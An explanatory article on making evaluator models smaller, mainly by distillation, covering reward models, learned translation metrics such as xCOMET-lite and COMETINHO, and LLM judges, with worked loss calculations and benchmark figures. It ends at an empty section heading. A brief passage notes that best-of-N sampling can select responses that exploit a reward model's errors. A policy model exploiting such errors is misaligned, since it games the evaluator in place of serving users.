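# Small reward models and evaluation metrics: distillation, quantization and pruning

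## What evaluator models do and why their size matters

An evaluator is a machine learning model that scores or compares the outputs of another model, called the policy model. The policy model is usually a language model that writes answers, translations or code. During training, an evaluator's scores can determine which of the policy model's outputs a learning algorithm makes more likely. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the evaluator stands in for human raters. After training, developers use evaluators to filter data, choose among candidate outputs and compare systems. Many accurate evaluators have billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and a single project may call one millions of times. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to shrink evaluators without making them much worse.

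### Three kinds of evaluator

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should reflect human preference. Developers commonly start from an existing language model, replace the part that picks the next word with a layer that outputs a single number, and train the result on human comparisons of responses (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*). *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer, which explained the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition, got 4.48. An answer that wrongly said "entanglement" instead of "superposition" got 4.47, and a longer version of that wrong answer got 4.66.

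A learned metric scores text quality on a particular task, most often translation. For translation, its input is a source text, a candidate translation and, for many metrics, a human reference translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) gives the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" translated as "I don't speak Spanish!", which scores 25%. Some learned metrics, such as the translation metric xCOMET, also mark the faulty words. Larionov, Seleznyov and colleagues (2024) aim to compress xCOMET in *xCOMET-lite*.

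A judge is a language model that gives its verdict as text, with or without written reasoning. Given the same Italian sentence and a prompt to list the translation's errors, a judge might reply that "I" should be "we" and "Spanish" should be "Italian", and label both errors major. A short script can turn that list into a number. Under MQM, a scheme that human annotators of translations also use, a minor error generally subtracts one point and a major error five, so this translation would get −10. Some developers instead prompt a judge to rate one response or to pick the best of several. Judges tend to need more compute per verdict than reward models of the same size, because a reward model produces its number in one pass through the network, while a judge needs another pass for every token (word or piece of a word) it writes.

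### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The usual training data are trios: a prompt x, a response y_w that a rater preferred and a response y_l that the rater rejected. To turn these into a training signal, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers y_w depend only on the margin, the difference between the two scores:

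P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small, on average over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the correct answer about the cat is y_w and the short wrong answer is y_l, the margin is 4.48 − 4.47 = 0.01, σ(0.01) is 0.5025, and the loss is 0.688. This is almost the same as 0.693, the loss when the model gives both answers an equal chance of being preferred. With the long wrong answer as y_l, the margin is −0.18, the model gives the correct answer only a 45.5% chance of being preferred, and the loss rises to 0.787. A margin of +2 would reduce the loss to 0.127.

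The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 4.48 has no meaning in isolation. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − σ(margin), so pairs that the model already separates well have less effect on training. The size is about 0.50 at a margin of 0.01 and 0.12 at a margin of 2.

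### How researchers test evaluators

The standard test for reward models is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Lambert and colleagues built the benchmark RewardBench around it. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, often with a checkable reason for the choice, such as a bug in the rejected code. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Checkable reasons help because annotators often disagree when they judge by preference alone, which limits the accuracy a reward model can reach. Lambert and colleagues put that limit at 60 to 70% on some older preference test sets.

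Accuracy gives a correct ranking the same credit whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 2, so the short pair about the cat would count as a success. Accuracy can also overstate the quality of a reward model that has only learned to recognize the writing of strong language models, because benchmark makers often took the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. Liu and colleagues therefore had the same model write both responses to most of their prompts, and produced each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the "hard" comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, a leading reward model of 2024 reached 46.6% accuracy, which is worse than guessing.

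*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its prompts have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original, so a score of 75 on RewardBench 2 is a much better result than 75 on RewardBench.

Researchers test learned metrics against graded human ratings, often with Kendall's τ. They take every pair of translations and call it concordant if the metric and the human raters put the two in the same order, and discordant if not. For n translations,

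τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Four translations make six pairs, and a metric that orders five of them correctly has a Kendall's τ of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a random order gives about 0. If there are no ties, pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, is (1 + τ)/2. The largest version of xCOMET has a τ of 0.433 on news translations, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%. Real ratings do contain ties, and Larionov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure wrongly rewards metrics for predicting them. The organizers of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, now use an accuracy measure that corrects for ties, while IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* uses a variant of τ called τ-b.

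The choice of test can reverse a ranking of evaluators. In WMT's 2025 comparison, strong judges ranked highest at identifying which translation system was better overall, but three older methods that compare the output with a reference translation ranked highest on individual translations. One of them, chrF, has no neural network and only counts overlapping character sequences. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and do not fully explain it. It is at least a reason to be cautious about claims that an evaluator needs to be large.

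Best-of-N sampling tests an evaluator under conditions closer to actual use. The policy model produces N responses to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The quality of the returned responses shows how well the evaluator chooses. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, using 16 responses per prompt from one policy model with 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from seven test suites covering mathematics, coding, factual questions, instruction following and other skills. The reward models' average best-of-N performance had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

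That strong correlation does not hold everywhere. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well reward models track individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 between its ranking of reward models and their best-of-N results, and lower figures for two rival benchmarks. A larger N is not always safer either. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), more samples raise both the chance of a good response and the chance of one that exploits the reward model's errors.

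Benchmark scores predict training results even less well. Malik and colleagues also trained policy models against 17 reward models with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policy models of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little, apparently because they came from a different base model than the policy model. If this holds more widely, a small reward model that scores several points below a larger one may work almost as well for training, but it would give worse results in best-of-N.

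### Why the cost recurs

The largest xCOMET model, xCOMET-XXL, has 10.7 billion parameters. Larionov and colleagues estimate that filtering a crawled dataset of ten million translations with it would take 142.2 hours, or almost six days, on one good consumer graphics card (GPU), at roughly 0.05 seconds per translation. They estimate that this would use 42.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity, although the power draw they assume, 350 watts, would give nearly 50. The time is plausible given their speed measurements. On an RTX 3090, a consumer card, the metric scored about 24 translations per second without references and about 10 per second with them. At those speeds, ten million translations would take about 115 hours and 278 hours respectively.

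Six days on one GPU is manageable if it happens once, but teams seldom need only one run. A team that changes its crawl or adds a language has to filter again, and a team tuning a translation model may run the metric after every experiment.

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) distinguishes between one-time and recurring compute. In RLHF, a large reward model takes a lot of compute to run, but only during training, and everyone who later uses the policy model benefits. When a developer uses the reward model to route requests between models, filter synthetic data or guide a policy model as it generates text, the total compute keeps growing with use. In guided generation, it also grows with the number of candidate continuations the system explores.

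If a service answers a million queries a day with best-of-16, its evaluator scores 16 million responses daily, more than the whole crawl in the translation example. At 0.05 seconds each, that would keep more than nine GPUs busy around the clock, in addition to the computation for generating the responses. Halving the evaluator's running time would save half of that GPU time every day, whereas the same improvement in an RLHF run saves time only during that run.

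Translation evaluation with judges is also complex and costly to develop and deploy, according to *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026). Garland and Berger built their entry for WMT's 2026 evaluation task around cheaper models and prompts.

There are three main ways to reduce the computing resources a large evaluator needs. Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Quantization stores a network's weights, and sometimes the intermediate values it computes, in fewer bits. Pruning removes parts of a trained model, such as single weights, neurons, whole layers or some of the tokens it can output.

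### What "outperforms" can mean

Papers on small evaluators often report that a small model outperforms a larger one. That can be any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

To test a claim that a student beats its teacher, researchers need labels that the teacher did not supply, normally human ratings, because the teacher is right by definition on its own labels. The student that Larionov and colleagues distilled from xCOMET-XXL correlates less well with human ratings than its teacher does (τ = 0.388 versus 0.433).

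It does support the claim that a student beats other models of its own size. The student has 278 million parameters. Two established metrics with about 580 million each, COMET-22 and BLEURT-20, reach 0.361 and 0.365 on the same data. The teacher is still better, but this is the relevant comparison for someone who can only run a small metric.

The remaining claim, that a small model beats a larger one that other people built from other data, is common and easy to read too much into. On RewardBench 2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters from the Skywork series scored 84.1, ahead of a judge with 72 billion parameters (82.1) and of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge (79.5). These models also differ in training data, base model and output format, so the result mostly shows that such differences can outweigh a large difference in size. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models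 on Llama 3.1 in a controlled setup, the best version with 70 billion parameters scored 76.1 and the best with 8 billion scored 72.8. The organizers of WMT's evaluation task make the weaker, and probably safer, claim that small models are competitive. Their 2026 findings have the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page.

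Pan's results show that a small model's score can depend heavily on the setup. A 400-million-parameter model specialized in reasoning scored 91.2 on the reasoning section of RewardBench, against 90.6 for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. But the small model received both responses together and picked one, while in the standard test a reward model scores each response separately, and Pan acknowledges that the two results are not equivalent. Across all domains, a set of small specialized models averaged 86.4, against 91.0 for the large model. A single 400-million-parameter model trained on all the domains together scored 75.6.

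## Training a small metric on a large metric's scores

Human ratings for training learned metrics are scarce. For *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021) gathered the ratings that WMT had published in earlier years, which covered 479,000 translations in 12 languages, with English heavily overrepresented. A large metric can score far more text, including text in languages without human ratings, and a small model can learn from those scores. Researchers call this black-box distillation because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs.

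The developer first collects pairs of texts, such as a human reference and a machine translation. The translations vary widely in quality, because a small metric (the student) trained only on good ones could do well in training by giving everything a high score. The developer then runs the large metric (the teacher) on every pair, stores the scores, and trains the student to predict them. The student is usually a small pretrained language model with an added layer that outputs one number. A developer who also has some human ratings can finish with a short round of training on those.

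The usual loss is the squared error. If s_i is the student's score for pair i, t_i is the teacher's, and there are N pairs,

loss = (1/N) Σ (s_i − t_i)²

Suppose a teacher scores three translations of "Non parliamo italiano", giving 0.95 to "We don't speak Italian", 0.70 to "I don't speak Italian" and 0.25 to "I don't speak Spanish!" A half-trained student gives them 0.85, 0.75 and 0.45. Its errors are −0.10, 0.05 and 0.20, and the loss is the mean of their squares (0.01, 0.0025 and 0.04), which is 0.0175. The third translation contributes about three quarters of the loss, so the next training step will mostly lower the student's score for that one, even though the student already ranks all three correctly.

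Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, squared error also fixes the scale of the scores. Adding 0.1 to all three of the student's scores would leave every margin unchanged but raise the squared-error loss to 0.0375. A well-trained student should therefore stay close to the teacher's scale, which helps a team that already filters data at a fixed cutoff.

In white-box distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's internal states, such as the attention maps that record how strongly each token draws on the others, or the raw values behind the output probabilities. This gives the student much more information per text than a single score. But the developer needs access to the teacher's internals, which rules out models that companies offer only as a paid service, and normally has to keep both models in memory during training. xCOMET-XXL alone takes about 22 GB of GPU memory even with small batches,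 so Larionov and colleagues chose black-box distillation. With that method, the teacher has to run only once, and its stored scores can be used to train any number of students.

### FrugalScore: one pass instead of token matching

In October 2021, Pu and colleagues applied this method to text metrics, as did Kamal Eddine, Shang and colleagues (2021) in *FrugalScore*. *FrugalScore* avoids the word "distillation" because it originally meant matching a teacher's class probabilities, whereas the FrugalScore method matches a single score. Later researchers use the word for both.

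Their teachers were BERTScore and MoverScore, two metrics that compare a candidate text with a reference and involve no training on human ratings. BERTScore runs a pretrained language model on each text to get one vector per token, scaled to length 1. It then compares every token in the reference x with every token in the candidate y and keeps the best match for each:

R = (1/|x|) Σ_i max_j (x_i · y_j)

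P = (1/|y|) Σ_j max_i (x_i · y_j)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall (R) is high if the candidate covers everything in the reference, precision (P) is high if the candidate adds nothing that isn't in the reference, and F combines the two. Scoring a 25-token candidate against a 20-token reference takes 500 token comparisons. MoverScore replaces the best-match rule with an optimization problem, which is to find the smallest total change that turns the words of one text into those of the other. Solving this problem takes much longer than finding the best matches.

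The student takes the two texts as one sequence, with a special marker at the start and a separator between them. Tokens from one text can draw on tokens from the other, and by the last layer the vector at the start marker summarizes the whole pair. A linear layer turns this vector into the score. The student has no matching step, so anything it learns about matching has to come from the teacher's scores.

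The time saved depends on the teacher. Kamal Eddine and colleagues report that their students run 24 times faster on average, but nearly all of that gain comes from the MoverScore students. On their summarization data, MoverScore took 301 minutes and its smallest student took 1.5. BERTScore with a standard BERT model took 3.5 minutes, and its largest student was slightly slower. Across the BERTScore teachers alone, the average speedup works out to about 2 times.

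To train the students, Kamal Eddine and colleagues needed pairs of texts that were related in meaning but differed in wording and quality. They had four models summarize the same news articles, then paired the summaries of each article with each other and with the human-written summary. They translated film subtitles from English into French, Arabic or German and back again. They also masked and shuffled passages from Wikipedia and had a language model try to restore them. They sampled 4.5 million pairs from these sources. In a smaller experiment, leaving out the back-translated subtitles lowered the student's performance most. Adding pairs of unrelated texts also lowered it.

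The students were miniature versions of BERT with 4.4, 29 and 42 million parameters. Averaged across the three sizes, they kept 96.8% of their teachers' correlation with human ratings with 35 times fewer parameters, though no single student matches both figures. The smallest kept about 94% on average with 84 times fewer parameters, and the largest about 99% with 9 times fewer. Results also varied by task. On translation the smallest student kept only 88.6%, while on summaries some students scored slightly above their teachers.

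BERTScore can also run on a miniature BERT without distillation, which saves the compute needed for training. On summaries, the undistilled 4.4-million-parameter model had a correlation of 0.554 with human ratings, against 0.649 after distillation from standard BERTScore. On translation, distillation raised the correlation much less, from 0.376 to 0.384, and one of the other distilled models scored marginally below the undistilled version. The evidence for distilling at this size therefore comes mostly from summarization.

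Kamal Eddine and colleagues also tried the optional last step, fine-tuning on human ratings, with the 29-million-parameter student. The student reached an average correlation of about 0.64 when trained only on human ratings of summaries, 0.647 when trained only on the teacher's scores, and about 0.69 when trained on the teacher's scores and then on human ratings. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ somewhat, but using both kinds of training data seems to work better than using either alone.

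### Teachers trained on human ratings

Pu and colleagues distilled a metric that they had built by fine-tuning RemBERT on human ratings from WMT. RemBERT is a language model with 579 million parameters, pretrained on 104 languages. Small models perform worse with that many languages. When Pu and colleagues pretrained their small models on 18 languages instead, all of them got better at evaluating translations, and the smallest improved the most.

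Distillation offered a way around this. To get more text, they altered Wikipedia sentences in 13 languages by back-translating them and by swapping and deleting words, which gave 80 million pairs for the teacher to score. They also divided the languages into five groups of related or neighboring languages and trained a student for each. Most languages have few or no human ratings, so this would be impractical without a teacher to produce training data for each group. The table gives the students' agreement with human ratings for translations out of English, measured by a variant of Kendall's τ multiplied by 100. The teacher scores 52.3.

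| Student's parameters | Human ratings only | Teacher's scores on the same texts | Plus Wikipedia pairs | Plus five specialized students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 36.9 | 34.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| 45 million | 40.3 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| 167 million | 43.8 | 44.8 | 47.3 | 48.4 |

Replacing human ratings with the teacher's scores on the same texts made little difference, except that it hurt the smallest student. The larger gains came from having the teacher score new text. At least in this experiment, the teacher's scores helped because Pu and colleagues could produce as many as they wanted, not because the scores were better labels than human ratings.

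The largest student reached 92.6% of the teacher's performance with 29% of its parameters. The extra languages improved results for translations into Polish, which had no human ratings in the training data. On these translations, the 167-million-parameter model scored 33.0 after training on human ratings and 41.3 after distillation, compared with 45.4 for the teacher. A drawback of specialization is that five students of this size have about 835 million parameters in total, more than the teacher, although scoring any one translation takes only one student.

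*Searching for COMETINHO* (Rei, Farinha and colleagues, 2022) distilled COMET, a metric that uses the source sentence as well as the translation and the reference. Rei's doctoral thesis, *Robust, Interpretable and Efficient MT Evaluation with Fine-tuned Metrics* (2024), gives the details. The teacher was a group of five COMET models trained from different random starting points. The texts came from 25 million sentence pairs in 15 language pairs, which an automatic tool had screened for quality. For each source sentence, the team generated two translations, one directly and one through an intermediate language, expecting the second to be worse. This produced 45 million scored examples. The student had 119 million parameters, about a fifth of COMET's 582 million.

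On three well-resourced language pairs, the student's average τ was 0.258, against 0.271 for the original COMET. The gap was wider (0.344 against 0.392) on seven pairs that mostly involve languages with less data, such as Zulu, Bengali and Icelandic. For English to Hausa, the student scored 0.145, below the 0.186 of chrF, which only counts overlapping characters. Rei attributes the wider gap to the student's limited capacity, in line with Pu and colleagues. The limited range of languages in the distillation data may be another cause.

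The student was about twice as fast as COMET. Rei and colleagues got a similar speedup with no loss of accuracy by changing how the original model runs. They grouped sentences of similar length, which avoids computation on padding. COMET also processes the source, the translation and the reference separately, so a program that compares several translation systems can process each source and reference once and reuse the result. For eight systems, these two changes reduced the running time from 266 seconds to 92. A team with a slow metric should probably try these changes before training a student.

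### xCOMET-lite

Larionov and colleagues trained xCOMET-lite on scores from xCOMET-XXL, a teacher about 18 times the size of COMET. For the training data, they first sampled 500,000 sentence pairs each for Russian, German and Chinese with English from a large automatically mined collection. Mined pairs are often poor translations, and a poor reference would make the teacher's scores less reliable. They therefore scored every pair with xCOMET-XXL in its reference-free mode and set a cutoff at the 95th percentile, which was 1.0, the highest possible score, for Russian and German, and 0.85 for Chinese.

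Larionov and colleagues used the surviving pairs as sources and references. They then produced translations of varied quality, some with translation models of different sizes and ages. They made others by damaging the references: dropping 15% of the words, having a language model replace 15% of the words, translating the reference into French or Japanese and back, or combining back-translation with replacement. xCOMET-XXL then scored each translation from 0 to 1, this time with the reference, and labeled every token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. After removing duplicates and adding the reverse translation directions, the researchers had 14 million examples.

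The student is mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model with 278 million parameters and 12 layers, compared with 48 layers in the teacher's encoder. It learned to predict both the score and the token labels in one pass over the data. The labels should help because a score of 0.6 indicates only that something is wrong, while the labels also show where the errors are and how severe they are. Larionov and colleagues report no student trained on scores alone, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

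On news translations with references, xCOMET-lite has a τ of 0.388 and its teacher 0.432. The same student model trained only on human-labeled data reached 0.298. Without ties, this means it orders about 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 69% for xCOMET-lite. The human-labeled set had at most about 150,000 examples, roughly a hundredth of the distillation data, so this result agrees with the pattern in Pu and colleagues' table that a student gains from the amount of text a teacher can label. Larionov and colleagues did not fine-tune the distilled student on human ratings afterwards. That step helped FrugalScore, so it may also improve xCOMET-lite.

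The abstract says that xCOMET-lite keeps 92.1% of the teacher's quality, but its τ of 0.388 is only 89.8% of the teacher's 0.432. Larionov and colleagues do not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that they averaged two settings. On a second dataset, without references, the student's τ of 0.363 is 94.3% of the teacher's 0.385, and the mean of 89.8% and 94.3% is 92.1%. Anyone using the metric with references should expect the lower figure, 89.8%.

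Larionov and colleagues also make the doubtful claim that the student beats xCOMET-XL, the smaller published version of xCOMET (3.5 billion parameters), on English to Russian. The student's τ there is 0.422. One of their tables gives xCOMET-XL 0.414 on English to Russian and 0.448 on English to German, but another table has these two figures almost exactly swapped. If the second table is right, xCOMET-XL beats the student on Russian.

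On an RTX 3090, xCOMET-lite typically scores 146 translations per second with references and 352 without, both nearly 15 times as many as the teacher. Its peak memory use is 1.8 GB, compared with the teacher's 22.4 GB, so it fits on almost any recent graphics card. On an A100, a data-center GPU, it is only about 8 times as fast as the teacher with references and 5 times as fast without.

Filtering ten million crawled translations on the RTX 3090 would take the student about 8 hours and the teacher about 115. However, the teacher must first label the student's training data. At the measured speeds, xCOMET-XXL would take about 390 hours to score 14 million examples on the same card. The student would make up that time after four such filtering jobs, not counting the time needed to train it. Anyone who downloads the finished student avoids this work, but Larionov and colleagues chose a license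 that excludes commercial use. xCOMET has the same license, so a company might have to repeat the work with a different teacher.

### Later distilled metrics, and where xCOMET-lite stands

The same method can remove an input instead of parameters. In *COMETOID*, Gowda, Kocmi and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023) used COMET-22 to score translations with references, then trained a student to predict those scores from the source and the translation alone. The student is about as large as other metrics of its kind, but it can score translations that have no reference, such as those in a web crawl. One version, trained without any of the test translations, ranked translation systems slightly more accurately than its teacher according to one set of human ratings (84.8% against 83.9%), but clearly less accurately according to another (78.8% against 83.9%).

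More recent work uses judges as teachers. In *TQLite*, Jawade and Wolfe (2026) had a jury of OpenAI reasoning models, including o1 and o3, list the errors in translations and convert each list into a score. They kept only the 99,214 translations on which the jury's scores agreed perfectly and used another model to merge duplicate errors. They then trained students from Google's open Gemma 3 series to write the merged lists. Because these students are judges that generate text, they are trained with the usual language-model loss instead of squared error.

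The filter improved accuracy in a smaller experiment with 20,000 examples. Accuracy on individual translations was 53.5% when the training data included only cases of perfect agreement and 51.2% when it also included cases of low agreement. Jawade and Wolfe acknowledge that translations on which strong judges disagree are often the difficult ones, so the filter leaves few of these in the student's training data.

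Trained on all the data, the 12-billion-parameter student improved from 52.6% to 55.0%. The jury models score about 56% on the same test. It is unclear whether the 4-billion-parameter student improved. It scored 53.1% after training, but Jawade and Wolfe report 53.4% for the untrained model in one table and 50.0% in another, apparently with the same prompt.

Jawade and Wolfe did not test xCOMET-lite, but it can be compared indirectly with their distilled judge because both studies used human ratings from WMT 2022 and included COMET-22. On individual translations, COMET-22 reached 57.4%, ahead of the distilled judge with 12 billion parameters, and xCOMET-lite beat COMET-22 on the news portion of the ratings. So xCOMET-lite is probably more accurate than the distilled judge for scoring single translations when a reference is available, at about a fortieth of the size. The distilled judge works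 without references, and on single translations it is about level with COMET-Kiwi, an older learned metric that also needs no reference and scored 55.3%. The distilled judge is better at ranking whole systems, with an accuracy of 85.0%, against 83.9% for COMET-22 and 78.8% for COMET-Kiwi. Larionov and colleagues published no system rankings for xCOMET-lite, and they trained it on only three languages paired with English, so its accuracy for other languages is largely unknown.

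## Turning a large language model's judgments into a small reward model

A large language model can judge almost any kind of response, so many developers use one as the teacher for a small reward model. The small learned metrics described above copied their teachers' scores, but most distilled reward models learn from the teacher's choice between two responses, which is simpler than a score.

### The standard recipe

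The developer collects prompts, generates answers to each one with several language models, and randomly draws two answers per prompt. The teacher labels the better answer in each pair. The developer then trains the student on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, as with human preferences.

*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this recipe as a baseline for its own method. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 10,000 prompts from a public preference dataset. The teacher, either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B, rated two answers per prompt from 1 to 10, and the student, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, was trained to predict which answer had the higher rating. The student averaged 70.3 on RewardBench with GPT-4o's labels and 71.8 with Qwen3-14B's. On the "hard" comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, its accuracy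 was only 13.6% and 19.8%, respectively. This is far worse than guessing, so the student had apparently learned to prefer elaborate answers.

Better training data can help a small reward model match a much larger one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models of several sizes on preference pairs that people and language models had curated together. The smallest, built on Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 70.9 across seven benchmarks, slightly above the 70.1 of an earlier Skywork model with 8 billion. Larger Qwen3 versions trained on the same data score higher, with 77.8 at 4 billion parameters and 79.3 at 8 billion. The base model matters almost as much as size, since an 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.1 scores 85.8.

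Computer programs can sometimes provide better training labels than a large model. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) replaced GPT-4's labels in two preference datasets with the verdicts of judges written as programs, at about a fiftieth of the API cost. Reward models with 3 billion parameters scored 3.6 and 4.1 points higher on RewardBench when they were trained on the programs' labels than when they were trained on GPT-4's. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the comparison may be less favorable to programs with a current one.

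### What a choice between two responses leaves out

Suppose a teacher rates the answers to one prompt 9 and 2, and the answers to another 7 and 6. Both pairs get the same label, so if the student's margins are equal, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the scores within each pair apart equally hard. The loss also keeps falling however large the margin gets, even for the pair that the teacher considered almost equal. Raising that pair's margin from 2 to 5 lowers its loss from 0.127 to 0.007.

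The label also leaves out the reason for the preference. If the better answer is longer and has more headings, the label fits "prefer correct answers" and "prefer long answers with headings" equally well. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is common, because two answers drawn independently usually differ in length, format and style as well as quality. The poor results on RM-Bench's hard comparisons support their argument.

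Judges that write out their reasoning can have the same problem. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) considers judges trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final verdict. This reward does not use written explanations of why one response is better, even if the training data include them. It also gives every token the same credit, including those where the judge chooses which criteria to apply.

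### RM-Distiller: small edits and graded margins

To get more out of the teacher, RM-Distiller has the teacher edit rejected answers, uses how strongly the teacher prefers one answer over another, and trains the student on text the teacher writes.

The editing step starts with the teacher's own answer to the prompt, which serves as an example of a good answer. The teacher explains why the rejected answer is worse, then changes it as little as possible to make it as good as its own. In one example, the question is how to get the last element of a list in Python. The rejected answer recommends L[0], which returns the first element. The edited answer recommends L[-1] and is otherwise identical. Because the two answers barely differ in length or style, the student has to learn from the error itself. The edited pairs join the original ones in the training set.

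The teacher then scores the edited answer. When it scored two nearly identical answers side by side, it often gave them the same or nearly the same score. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the teacher's explanation and edit in the conversation, state the rejected answer's earlier score, and ask the teacher to score the edited answer on the same scale. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, this raised the student's RewardBench average from 75.8 to 78.7. The teacher could inflate these scores, because it is grading its own edit just after explaining what was wrong with the original. That may do little harm as long as bigger improvements still get bigger margins.

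A filter then removes edited pairs whose two scores are too close. A minimum gap of 3 points worked best, giving an average of 80.2. With no minimum, the four category scores average about 76.9, which does not match the published average of 79.2. A minimum of 4 points gave 79.9, perhaps because it also removes useful examples of subtle differences.

The student learns from the scores through a squared error on the margin. If r is the student's score, s is the teacher's, and y_w and y_l are the better and worse answers to prompt x,

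margin loss = [(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) − (s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l))]²

Suppose the teacher gave the L[0] answer a 2 and the edited answer an 8, a margin of 6. A half-trained student gives them 0.3 and 1.5, a margin of 1.2. The margin loss is (1.2 − 6)² = 23.04, so training will push the scores much further apart. The Bradley-Terry loss for the same pair is only 0.26, because the student already ranks the answers correctly. If the student's margin later grows to 6.5, the margin loss is 0.25 and training pulls the scores slightly together, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing them apart. Unlike the squared error used to train small metrics, the margin loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

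The last addition is meant to limit forgetting. A language model that trains only to produce scores can lose some of its general command of language, which it needs for judging unfamiliar text. RM-Distiller keeps the student's original output layer, which predicts the next token, and trains it on the teacher's own answers:

language loss = average over tokens t of [−α log P_S(y_t) + β Σ_v P_T(v) log(P_T(v) / P_S(v))]

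Here y_t is the token that the teacher actually wrote at position t, v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and P_S and P_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities given the text so far. The α part rewards the student for predicting the teacher's words. The β part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every token. The total is

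total loss = (1 − α − β) × margin loss + language loss

Setting both weights to 0.2 worked best. GPT-4o does not provide the probabilities that the β term needs, so β is 0 when GPT-4o is the teacher.

Zhou and colleagues added the components one at a time. The table gives the student's RewardBench average and its accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons for each teacher.

| Training | RewardBench (GPT-4o) | RM-Bench hard (GPT-4o) | RewardBench (Qwen3-14B) | RM-Bench hard (Qwen3-14B) |
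|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 70.3 | 13.6 | 71.8 | 19.8 |
| Margin loss instead | 72.7 | 19.0 | 75.7 | 25.3 |
| Plus edited pairs | 76.8 | 34.6 | 78.7 | 30.3 |
| Plus language loss | 79.5 | 32.2 | 80.2 | 34.6 |

Every step raises the student's RewardBench average, and the complete method brings it to only a few points below its teachers' averages. The edits reduced the students' bias toward elaborate answers, but on the hard comparisons the finished students still score the more elaborate wrong answer higher about two thirds of the time. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the edits also lowered accuracy on the easy comparisons, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, from 90.9% to 79.8%. Adding the language loss brought it back up to 86.4%.

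The contribution of each part is less certain than the total. The edited pairs also enlarge the training set, which could account for some of their benefit. But adding rewritten text does not always help. RMBoost, an older method in which the teacher makes its own answers better or worse, scored 67.3 on RewardBench with GPT-4o, below the baseline, and 75.2 with Qwen3-14B.

The evidence for matching margins instead of absolute scores is also mixed. With GPT-4o as the teacher, students trained to predict its absolute scores reached 74.5, compared with 72.7 for the margin loss. With Qwen3-14B, the margin loss did better, at 75.7 compared with 74.0. The benefit of the language loss also depends on the teacher, since predicting the teacher's words added 2.7 points with GPT-4o but only 0.2 with Qwen3-14B, where most of the gain came from the KL part. Zhou and colleagues compared weights and filter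 thresholds on the same benchmarks they use to report results, so the final scores are probably slightly too high.

RM-Distiller's advantage over the standard recipe is much larger when data are scarce. With 1,000 prompts and GPT-4o as the teacher, a student trained with the standard recipe scored 50.3, no better than guessing, while one trained with RM-Distiller scored 76.1. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the scores were 64.6 and 76.4. Training on the full 10,000 prompts took about three GPU hours, so a team could reasonably train a separate student for a specialized field.

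Zhou and colleagues also used the reward models to train a policy model with 8 billion parameters. When trained with PPO, the policy model had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat ability, of 16.9% with RM-Distiller's reward model and 14.3% with the baseline's. Two other learning algorithms gave similar gains. However, GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge in this test, so the policy model may partly have learned GPT-4o's preferences. Five human experts also scored customer-service replies from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.5 with RM-Distiller's reward model and 3.4 with the baseline's. This difference is small, although Zhou and colleagues call it a large margin.

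### Compressing written reasoning into a score

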